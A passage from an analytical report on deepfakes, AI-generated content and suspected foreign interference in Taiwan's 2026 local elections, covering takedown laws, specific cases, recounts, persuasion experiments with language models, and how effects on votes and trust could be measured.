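Forensic tests may also be inconclusive. In 2023 a video appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice-premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. The police said they could not conclusively prove that it was fake. A candidate who gets such a result has paid for the examination but still has no right to demand the video's removal.

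Another, simpler reason is probably that anyone can report a fake to a platform without a fee or a police certificate, so a campaign in a hurry will try that first. The formal procedure is mainly useful when a platform refuses.

More people might have used a broader law, but it could also have been harder to defend in court. Lin compares Taiwan's law with one in California that let candidates, election officials and even voters who received a deceptive deepfake sue whoever spread it. A federal judge blocked that law within weeks in 2024 and struck it down the next year on free-speech grounds. Taiwan's law has never faced a constitutional challenge, but no case has arisen that could prompt one.

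Taiwan seems to have had more success against fraud. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, says deepfake impersonation scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, after a law passed in 2024. Tang is not a neutral judge of Taiwan's digital policy, however, and scams such as fake investment advertisements are an easier target than political content, which people can defend as satire.

No newer law filled the gap before the vote. The Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence, enacted in December 2025, sets out seven principles and a framework for future rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In 2022, the government withdrew a platform bill modeled on the European Union's Digital Services Act amid public fears of censorship, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Many voters remember martial law, which lasted until 1987.

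### A demand in Changhua

The closest thing to a test of Article 51-3 came on 10 September. Chen Su-yueh, the DPP's candidate for magistrate of Changhua county, said that deepfakes on Facebook and Threads showed her saying things she had not said. Somebody had paid to promote them as advertisements. Her campaign went to the police and demanded that the platforms remove them within two days, as the Act requires, Newtalk reported.

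But the two-day limit applies to a platform only after the candidate has supplied police findings. Chen's campaign said it had given evidence to the police but did not say they had examined the clips. Reports in late September that the commission had still received no requests also suggest that her demand did not go through the full procedure. It is unclear whether she or anyone else completed the procedure in October or November.

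The clips were paid advertisements, so the platforms should have had payment details for whoever promoted them. That could make the case easier to solve than one with an anonymous account, although a buyer can use someone else's card.

### The film that borrowed the president's voice

On 24 July Wei Chun-yu, a former head of new media for the KMT, released a short film about cooking oil contaminated with benzopyrene, which causes cancer. The film promoted the next day's KMT protest over the government's handling of the scandal. Its narrator introduces himself as benzopyrene, in a voice that Lin calls nearly indistinguishable from President Lai's. Taipei's KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an, who was seeking re-election, later said he had asked Wei's team for the film.

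Two police officers went to Wei's home on the afternoon of the protest. He had already left for it, and they found only his father, who had lived under martial law and asked what gave them the right to come. Wei said in Upmedia's *刑事局登門關切《油不得你》 萊爾校長小編嗆賴政府「玻璃心」* (2026) that the police had "suggested" he consider for himself whether to take the film down.

The Criminal Investigation Bureau said it was checking a complaint from a member of the public and had not asked for removal. Two days later, the DPP made that denial harder to believe when it defended the police in a statement carried by 台灣好新聞, saying they had given notice to take the film down in accordance with the law.

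On 28 July Taipei prosecutors opened a file on suspected forgery without naming a suspect, CNA reported. The interior ministry thought the film might also break defamation and personal data laws. Article 51-3 did not apply because Lai was not a candidate.

The government based its case on the copying of a person's voice. The Presidential Office said that free speech protects humour and satire but does not allow anyone to use another person's voice without permission. The DPP added that the Supreme Court treats a voiceprint as personal data, and asked whether fraudsters could also copy voices and call it free speech.

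The DPP also accused the opposition of double standards. The TPP had gone to the police over the Ko recording, and the DPP said investigators had since traced the recording's source abroad. KMT politicians had complained about fakes during their party's 2025 leadership contest. The KMT legislator Lu Ming-che had taken legal action over an imitation of his voice, according to ETtoday's *非首例！萊爾校長深偽賴清德聲音被調查* (2026).

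The KMT called the visit censorship. Chen I-hsin, its head of communications, said the film was political satire and unlikely to mislead anyone. He asked whether the police had finished analysing it before the visit, and said that police-state methods would frighten other critics into silence, 台灣好新聞 reported. He also complained that the government had reacted to a film in a day but had not established the facts of the oil scandal in more than a month.

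Newtalk quoted Chiang as saying the government had deliberately chosen the day of the protest. That is possible, but the film came out only the day before, so any quick response would have fallen on that day.

The KMT has the better argument about deception. The fakes of Ko and of the KMT's leadership candidates were meant to pass as real, while Wei's narrator says in his first sentence that he is a carcinogen. The film would probably not count as a deepfake under the Act's definition. The government's argument about personal data is stronger because it does not depend on anyone being fooled, but if applied consistently, it would cover AI impressions of politicians from every party.

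Wei kept the film online. On 3 August he released a sequel with the same voice. The narrator again gives his name as benzopyrene and says that surely nobody will mistake him this time. Newtalk reported that the sequel carried a notice saying AI had produced the sound and some of the pictures. A week earlier, the law professor Chin Meng-hua told CNA that anyone who uses AI to imitate a real person for political purposes should have to label the result. He also wanted clearer penalties for deliberately passing off such imitations as genuine.

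The dispute continued after the labelled sequel came out. That day, a DPP council candidate filed a criminal complaint against Chiang, and the KMT side responded with complaints against two DPP politicians, according to NOWnews' *深偽風暴擴大！綠小雞前腳告發蔣萬安 藍營反告黃偉哲、王定宇* (2026).

The police found Wei within a day because he had signed his work. By then, the anonymous makers of the noxparable videos had been mocking the same president for more than a year. Because the police can rarely reach anyone in China, a crackdown on fakes will mostly affect Taiwanese people, even if lawmakers aimed it at foreign operators.

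The KMT side has also treated satire as a legal matter. In April, the campaign office of Lee Sze-chuan, the KMT's candidate for mayor of New Taipei, said it would take legal action against a cartoonist over an alleged deepfake image (Huang and Wang, 2026, *Lee Sze-chuan Accuses Deepfake Image of Defamation and Plans Legal Action*).

### Taiwanese campaigns use AI too

In August the KMT introduced an AI-generated spokeswoman whose name and face resemble those of its leader, Cheng Li-wun. She comments on cash handouts, the defence budget and food safety in short videos, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The party openly presents her as an AI character, so she isn't the kind of fake persona the DPP warned about.

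Wei's team made its autumn series about the election entirely with AI. He told the newspaper that similar animation would have cost ten times as much without it. In one episode, a doctor carrying a syringe says he can't get through a day without his drugs. The character's name is a pun on the "Yang wave" slogan of Puma Shen's supporters, and the joke refers to a dispute over Shen's past remarks on drug policy. Wei said his team made the series on its own initiative to support Chiang.

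The deepfake that showed Shen taking drugs used the same theme, so a voter could have seen the accusation first as a cartoon and then as apparent footage. The shared theme is not evidence that Wei was involved in the deepfake, because a well-known controversy is useful to both satirists and forgers.

AI images were already part of Taiwan's domestic political arguments. Tracy Weener and Herbert Chang collected 62,321 Threads posts about the Bluebird Movement, the 2024 protests against a bill to expand the legislature's powers. They found cute, harmless-looking AI images that served as partisan attacks, according to Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan’s 2024 Protests* (2026). An AI cartoon attacking a Taiwanese politician is not in itself evidence of foreign involvement.

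### Reports to the platforms

Meta took down the fake recording of Shen in 73 minutes, the fastest documented removal. The digital ministry had helped pass on the report. At that speed, a platform could remove a fake released on the eve of an election.

But Shen was the ruling party's candidate in the most closely watched race, and a candidate for village chief might not get the same attention. Removing one copy leaves any others online, and people who have already heard the recording do not learn that it was false.

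The largest removal, of the nearly 2,700 Threads accounts, probably mattered less. Taiwanese officials could confirm only that some were gone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*. If Meta described the accounts correctly, few voters would have noticed their removal. It may still have stopped someone from using them in the final week.

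It is unclear whether Meta also removed the roughly 260 accounts that had spread AI-generated videos, which had a real audience. The removals did not stop the widely read suspected accounts that Doublethink Lab described after the vote.

### Prosecutors and police

On 3 June the Supreme Prosecutors Office told every district office to set up a centre for major disinformation cases. Under the plan, the centres could publish clarifications, ask platforms to remove material, or ask the police to have a website's address blocked, according to CNA's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026). Taipei's office took charge of cases of national importance.

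This was the official measure closest to what the DPP requested in August, because a prosecutor can issue a clarification without waiting for a court. But the office also said that candidates were primarily responsible for getting deepfakes of themselves removed and had to pay for the examination. It told prosecutors and police to advise candidates to follow that procedure, so a centre could refer a candidate back to it even though nobody had used it.

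Police had handled 251 disinformation cases by mid-November, but that figure doesn't show how many fakes they stopped. They could do least about posts from foreign addresses. Chew reports that Kuo Shih-chieh, deputy head of the police, said the number of controversial false posts unrelated to the election had risen significantly in 2026, and that a high proportion of them came from such addresses.

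Criminal cases are too slow to correct anything during a campaign. A man surnamed Wu reposted a defamatory fake photo of Shen on 7 June. Prosecutors deferred the charge for two years on condition that he attend legal education sessions, according to Taipei Times' *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026). That news came four months after the repost, even though the case was simple and Wu had confessed.

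A contested case can take years. In August prosecutors indicted Hou Han-ting, the New Party councillor who later accused Shen's side of paying for online praise, over unverified claims he allegedly made during the 2024 campaign. The charge, reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taipei councilor indicted for alleged election law violations* (2026), does not concern AI. Such prosecutions may deter people in Taiwan from spreading falsehoods, but they come too late to help voters identify what is false.

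### How fast were the corrections?

Measured against the DPP's demand for quicker corrections, the response times varied enormously.

| Material | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recording of Shen | Meta removed it | 73 minutes from the report |
| Wei's film | Police visited his home | One day from release |
| Deepfake under Article 51-3 | Platform must act | Up to two days, after a police examination |
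| Fake photo of Shen | Prosecutors deferred the charge | About four months from the repost |
| Blue Sky 1010's allegations | Police announced first findings | Five days after the vote |
| Hou's claims in the 2024 campaign | Prosecutors indicted him | More than two and a half years |

Removing a recording or charging a suspect doesn't explain to voters what was wrong, so none of these measures is a correction in the DPP's sense. Fact-checkers provided those explanations, as when Fact Link exposed the Shen drug video nearly three weeks before the vote.

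Rumours about voting rules are easier to correct, because the rules are public and the same stories return at each election. One message that spread before the 2024 vote was that anyone who mentioned the presidential election on Facebook or LINE after midnight on 3 January would be fined NT$500,000. A volunteer on Cofacts replied that this was a confusion of two old rules, one against campaigning on election day and one against publishing polls in the last ten days before it.

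Nobody had a comparable answer to Blue Sky 1010's sexual allegations. Article 51-3 could not have helped with the hints and gossip, because they were not deepfakes. Even for a face-swapped video, a candidate would have needed the police findings by about 26 November for the two-day limit to expire before the vote. Most of the allegations came in the final three days, so a candidate would have had roughly a day to find the video, pay for an examination and get the result.

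## Did the interference change votes?

The result cannot show whether the interference changed votes. The DPP lost the race for mayor of Taipei, where its candidate had been a main target of the fakes, but it gained ground in much of the rest of Taiwan. Both outcomes have explanations unrelated to Beijing, and nobody can observe how people would have voted without the fake accounts and videos.

### The result and the recounts

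The KMT won 11 of the 22 mayor and magistrate posts on 28 November, the DPP won 10, double its 2022 total, and an independent won one. The DPP received the most votes across the island, 48.0% to the KMT's 46.9%, according to *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026), a page on the election data site Sondagio. The DPP led by roughly 150,000 votes out of about 12.5 million.

The "noxparable" network had mocked Puma Shen, who lost in Taipei to the KMT's Chiang Wan-an by 45.7% to 53.7%. It had also flattered Ko Chih-en, who lost in Kaohsiung to the DPP's candidate by seven points.

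The Central Election Commission confirmed all 22 winners on 4 December, but courts were still recounting votes in two of the races. A runner-up who loses by no more than 0.3% of the valid votes can ask for a recount, and the court then has 20 days to finish it (陳, 2026, *4場選戰聲請驗票 雲林花蓮20天內重計*).

In Yunlin, a farming county in the west, the DPP's Liu Chien-kuo led the KMT's Chang Chia-chun by 173 votes, 178,357 to 178,184. The recount began on 7 December and covered 81 of 638 ballot boxes on the first day. Both candidates' totals reportedly fell, but the DPP said the gap had barely changed, according to 三立新聞網's *雲林驗票「2陣營得票數下修」！3票匭異常溢領 1箱竟多17張* (2026). Chang's lawyers said at least three boxes had surplus ballots, including one with 17 too many. The margin is so small that the recount could still change the winner.

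A change looks less likely in Hualien, on the east coast, where the KMT's Yu Shu-chen led the independent Chang Chun by 357 votes. *花蓮驗票今續驗 剩292所11日完成* (陳, 2026) reports that, by the two camps' own tallies, Chang gained six votes and Yu two in the first 22 boxes. At that rate, Chang would gain about 60 votes on Yu across all 344 boxes. But the two places with the most voters were still to come, and the court did not expect to finish until 11 December.

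### Why the result proves little

The DPP's share of the vote rose by 6.5 points from 2022, but this doesn't show that the interference failed, because the party had other advantages. In *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), David Sacks cites forecasts of more than 13% economic growth, the fastest in nearly half a century, and an approval rating above 50% for President Lai. The KMT's leader, Cheng Li-wun, was so unpopular that many of her party's candidates kept their distance from her. Sacks thinks local issues largely decided the races.

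With those advantages, the DPP might have gained eight points if nobody had interfered. Or it might have gained only five, and the rest of its actual gain came from supporters who turned out because news of Chinese fakes angered them. The actual gain fits both possibilities.

Shen's defeat is just as ambiguous. The DPP has not won Taipei since 1994, and he started about 30 points behind in the polls, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026). He finished eight points behind. He gained that much ground while the fakes were circulating, which makes it harder to blame them for his defeat, though he might have gained more without them.

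Polls can't show how the anonymous account Blue Sky 1010 affected his support either, because it released most of its allegations in the last 72 hours, during the ten-day ban on publishing polls. The parties may have private polls from that week, but they have little reason to publish them.

View counts don't show whether votes changed, or even how many people saw the posts. The 25 million views of suspected accounts on Threads could have come from 250,000 people who each saw a hundred posts. Some of those viewers already disliked the DPP, some were DPP supporters looking for something to mock, and some may have been software. The counts also don't show whether viewers lived in Taiwan or were old enough to vote.

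### How few votes can decide a race

An effect too small for any survey to detect could still have decided a close race. In Yunlin, 87 people switching from Liu to Chang would have reversed the result, which is about one in every 4,100 people who voted for either of them. If Liu's voters had stayed home instead of switching, it would have taken 174 of them. Using a fake persona to persuade a DPP supporter not to vote therefore shifts the margin half as much as converting that supporter to the KMT, but is probably easier.

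If one Yunlin voter in a hundred had seen a fake video, and one in forty of those viewers had switched to the KMT because of it, about 90 people would have changed their votes, enough for Chang to win the county. These proportions are invented, but neither is far-fetched.

However, the closest races were mostly not ones that attacks on the DPP could have decided in the KMT's favour.

| Race | Winner | Margin | Switches needed to reverse it | Could attacks on the DPP have decided it? |
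|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Douliu, a city in Yunlin | KMT | 27 votes | 14 people | Yes |
| Yunlin magistrate | DPP | 173 votes | 87 people | No, unless they backfired |
| Hualien magistrate | KMT | 357 votes | 179 people | Unlikely, because the runner-up was an independent |
| Mayor of Taichung | DPP | 2.3 points | 1.1% of voters | No, unless they backfired |
| Mayor of New Taipei | KMT | 3.0 points | 1.5% of voters | Yes, with a larger effect |
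| Mayor of Keelung | KMT | 3.7 points | 1.8% of voters | Yes, with a larger effect |
| Mayor of Taipei | KMT | 8.1 points | 4.0% of voters | Only with a very large effect |

The DPP won Yunlin, so attacks on the party could have decided the race only by backfiring. The margin was small enough that Beijing's alleged campaign may have won the DPP the county if a few dozen people voted for Liu because they were annoyed about Chinese fakes. There is no evidence that this happened.

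Douliu is a better example of a race that interference could have tipped. The KMT's candidate won by 21,979 votes to 21,952, and the DPP's candidate also asked for a recount. Nobody has reported any fakes about the Douliu race, but general attacks on the DPP would have reached voters there too. Those attacks could have switched the 14 votes needed to change the result, but so could bad weather, a rude canvasser or a popular council candidate.

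To have decided the result in Taipei, the fakes would have had to switch the votes of 4% of all voters, or about one in 13 of the people who voted for Chiang. If half the city's voters saw the fakes, that would be 8% of those who saw them. That seems unlikely, because many of them would have been firm supporters of one party, and Shen had denied the main stories. Smaller shifts would have been enough in New Taipei and Keelung, but the best-documented fakes were mostly about Shen, Lai and Tsai, not the candidates there.

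### What experiments on AI persuasion found

Experiments can measure a message's effect more reliably than elections can, because researchers decide who receives the message. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In its three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

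Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes and about seven turns.

Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained.

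These figures are points on a scale of agreement, not percentages of people who changed sides. A participant who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement, and a voter who likes Shen ten points less may still vote for him.

Some participants in the study only read a 200-word message that a model had written, which is closer to a post on Threads than a conversation is. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. So a written argument can have most of the effect of a conversation, at least when people are paid to read it.

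*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) came closer to a real election by testing views of candidates. Three experiments took place during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In each, participants talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

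The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but they changed people's preferences more than political video adverts typically do. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to another researcher's summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the models could also move people towards the candidate they liked less. That matters more for an election than making a candidate's existing supporters more enthusiastic.

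Models have improved since these experiments, and a 2026 paper reports that *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's size mattered less than how its developers had trained it. After training for persuasion, a small model that anyone can download moved opinion by about nine points, up from about six, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator in China would therefore not have needed an American company's best model.

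### Tailoring added little

The DPP's warning about "precision delivery" assumes that a message works better if it suits the person who reads it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They told the model what the participant thought about the issue at the start, and why.
- They trained models on conversations that came with such opinions and nine other facts about each participant, including age, gender and party.
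- They used a second model, trained on the same kind of information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the effect of an ordinary persuasive conversation, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States.

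Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from interaction, whereas in the British study conversation was much more persuasive than a written message. The results may differ because the studies used different issues or kinds of conversation. The two studies broadly agree on tailoring.

In the British study, models were more persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so two more claims added more than using everything the model could learn about the participant. The claims didn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

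If this holds in Taiwan, GoLaxy's 23 million household records would have done little to improve an operator's messages, but they could still have helped the operator choose whom to reach. A message that persuades one reader in a hundred could matter more if it goes to undecided voters in Douliu than to committed KMT voters in Taipei. The experiments did not test this use of data, because the researchers had already recruited the people who would receive the messages.

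### From a paid experiment to a passing post

The experiments probably overstate what a single post can do. Participants were paid and spent several minutes talking to the model, while someone scrolling through Threads may look at a post for two seconds. The experiments also measured opinions right after the conversation, whereas a voter who sees a fake three weeks before the election has time to forget it, read a denial or hear the other side.

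Opinions about a policy are also easier to change than votes. Participants had presumably not thought much about many of the 707 issues. By November, Taipei's voters had been hearing about Shen for months, and most of them already supported a party.

In other ways the experiments may understate the effect. Participants in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so they could be on their guard. A follower of a fake persona on Threads thinks the persona is a real, disappointed DPP voter. The follower may also see the persona's posts every day for months, and neither study tested that much repetition.

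The content also differed. The models in the experiments made arguments, while the noxparable videos showed Lai in a McDonald's uniform and Blue Sky 1010 dropped hints about a candidate's private life. Studies of fact-filled conversations provide little evidence of the effects of ridicule or sexual rumour.

In Taiwan, the closest thing to these experiments was the tactic of sending voters to ask Meta's chatbot about the rumours. Those voters did talk to an AI, but nobody had instructed it to argue against Shen. It could have repeated the rumours or told voters there was no evidence for them. Meta could check its records to see which it did.

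The experiments therefore make it plausible that AI-written political content changed some opinions in Taiwan, but they can't show how many votes, if any, it changed. Multiplying seven points by 25 million views would not give a valid estimate.

### Did it damage trust?

Many researchers and officials think winning votes is not the main aim. The experts who spoke to Chew said disinformation can leave people tired, divided and less confident in democracy even if it doesn't affect how they vote. Kuo Shih-chieh, the deputy police chief, said even false posts unrelated to the election were meant to make people doubt the government and the democratic system. Wu reports that Taiwan's authorities have accused Beijing of trying to spread distrust of the electoral system, and that Beijing rejects the accusation.

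This theory is plausible but hard to disprove, because its supporters could say that the interference worked if the DPP loses and that the aim was always distrust if the DPP wins. The theory needs evidence, separate from the election result, that people's trust fell and that the interference caused the fall.

Surveys show that Taiwanese people were worried about false information well before the campaign. In October 2025, researchers led by National Taiwan University surveyed 2,755 adults online. *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (Sung, 2026) reports that 97% said they had come across false information, and the same share thought it had already seriously affected society.

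But about 95% of respondents said that scam groups produced false information often or every day, compared with 73% for politicians and 71% for foreign actors. Respondents also encountered investment scams more often than political falsehoods, so scams may be why some voters no longer believe videos.

More than 70% of respondents were confident that they could recognise false content made with AI, and 64% judged information mainly by their own knowledge and experience. The survey did not test how well they could recognise such content. Such confidence could make people easier to fool with a good fake, and could also lead them to reject a genuine recording because it looked odd to them.

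People who know that AI can fake any voice have a reason to doubt real evidence, so a politician caught on tape can exploit that doubt by calling the recording a deepfake. The police failed to settle whether the 2023 hotel video of Cheng Wen-tsan was fake, so voters could believe whichever version suited their politics. Nobody has shown that a Taiwanese politician avoided the consequences of a genuine recording this way in 2026, but a successful case would be hard to detect.

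Warnings about fakes, such as the DPP's "three don'ts", can also make people doubt genuine material. But the survey suggests that people can worry about false information and still trust fact-checkers. About 79% of respondents knew of fact-checking organisations, up from 59% in 2023, and nearly 70% viewed them positively.

The survey took place a year before the vote, so it can serve as a starting point but can't show what the campaign did. It also relied on an online panel and asked people what they believed about misinformation, not how it had affected them. The Reuters Institute found that trust in news fell by five points in a year, but this doesn't show why trust fell.

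### Doubts that began at home

The strongest doubts about the 2026 count came from mistakes made in Taiwan. On election night in Yunlin, the KMT's tally put Chang Chia-chun ahead by 863 votes, and a screen at her headquarters showed her as the winner. Within five minutes, another tally had Liu ahead by 93, according to *雲林縣長選戰劉建國只贏173票 張嘉郡將聲請要求驗票* (謝, 2026). The final result came after 11pm, once officials had recounted a ballot box whose figures didn't match.

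Three days later, KMT legislator Hsu Yu-chen listed her party's suspicions at a press conference (邱, 2026, *雲林縣重新驗票 國民黨團：呼籲司法單位客觀公正驗票還原選舉真相*). She said more than 100 polling stations had changed their figures after confirming them, and that Liu had gained over 900 votes in some townships after counting ended. Officials explained that voters had put ballots for magistrate in the box for councillors. Hsu found it suspicious that nearly all of these ballots were for one candidate.

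愛傳媒's *雲林173票、花蓮357票差距陷驗票攻防 雲林明啟動、花蓮首日完成52處* (2026) reports that two voter rolls and a bag of unused ballots were also still missing on 6 December. The election commission thought that staff might have put them in the wrong bags, as they had with two other bags of unused ballots. None of this proves fraud, but a KMT supporter who had seen the word "elected" on a screen could have become suspicious without any prompting from a Chinese troll.

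Foreign accounts could amplify such doubts, as they have other Taiwanese disputes. A rumour based on a real missing voter roll would be harder to refute than an invented rumour. So far nobody has publicly linked the doubts about Yunlin to Beijing.

The losing candidates mostly acted as if they still trusted the system. Chang Chia-chun went to court, and so did Chang Chun in Hualien, though Chang Chun complained of an election "full of doubts about fairness". Shen told his supporters in Taipei he knew some of them doubted the result, but said "The results are real" and asked them to believe in Taiwan's democracy. Turnout was about 65%, which doesn't suggest that voters had given up on elections, though it might have been higher without the posts urging them to stay at home.

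### What data would settle it?

Platforms have the most useful data. Meta could identify which real users in Taiwan saw posts from the fake accounts, when and how often. But comparing those users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who follow accounts that attack the DPP tend to dislike the party already. Researchers would need to compare similar people whose exposure to the posts differed only by chance.

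When a platform removes a fake account, researchers may be able to compare users who saw a post with users who did not. If Meta deletes the account at noon, followers who usually log on in the morning will have seen that day's post, and those who log on in the evening will not. Researchers could ask both groups how they voted, provided the groups were otherwise similar. A platform could also run an experiment by hiding suspected posts from a random selection of users, but that would be hard to defend ethically because it would knowingly leave the posts up for everyone else.

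Surveying the same people several times would also help. Pollsters may keep interviewing during the last ten days as long as they don't publish until after the vote. If they had asked the same Taipei voters about Shen on 24 November and again on 29 November, and asked which stories they had heard, there would be at least some evidence about Blue Sky 1010. People misremember what they have seen, so it would be better if volunteers also let researchers record what appeared on their phones.

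Even good data could reveal only fairly large effects. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 39,000 people who saw the posts and 39,000 who didn't to detect a difference in support of one percentage point between the two groups. Detecting a shift of about 0.024 percentage points, which would have reversed the result in Yunlin, would require roughly 68 million people in each group, about three times Taiwan's population of 23 million.

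To measure trust, researchers could ask the same people before and after the election whether they trusted officials to count the votes honestly, and compare those who had seen the fakes with similar people who had not. They would have to compare supporters of the same party, because people whose side has lost often trust the count less. To measure doubt about genuine recordings, they could show a random half of participants a deepfake or a warning about deepfakes, then show everyone a real clip and count how many in each half called it fake.
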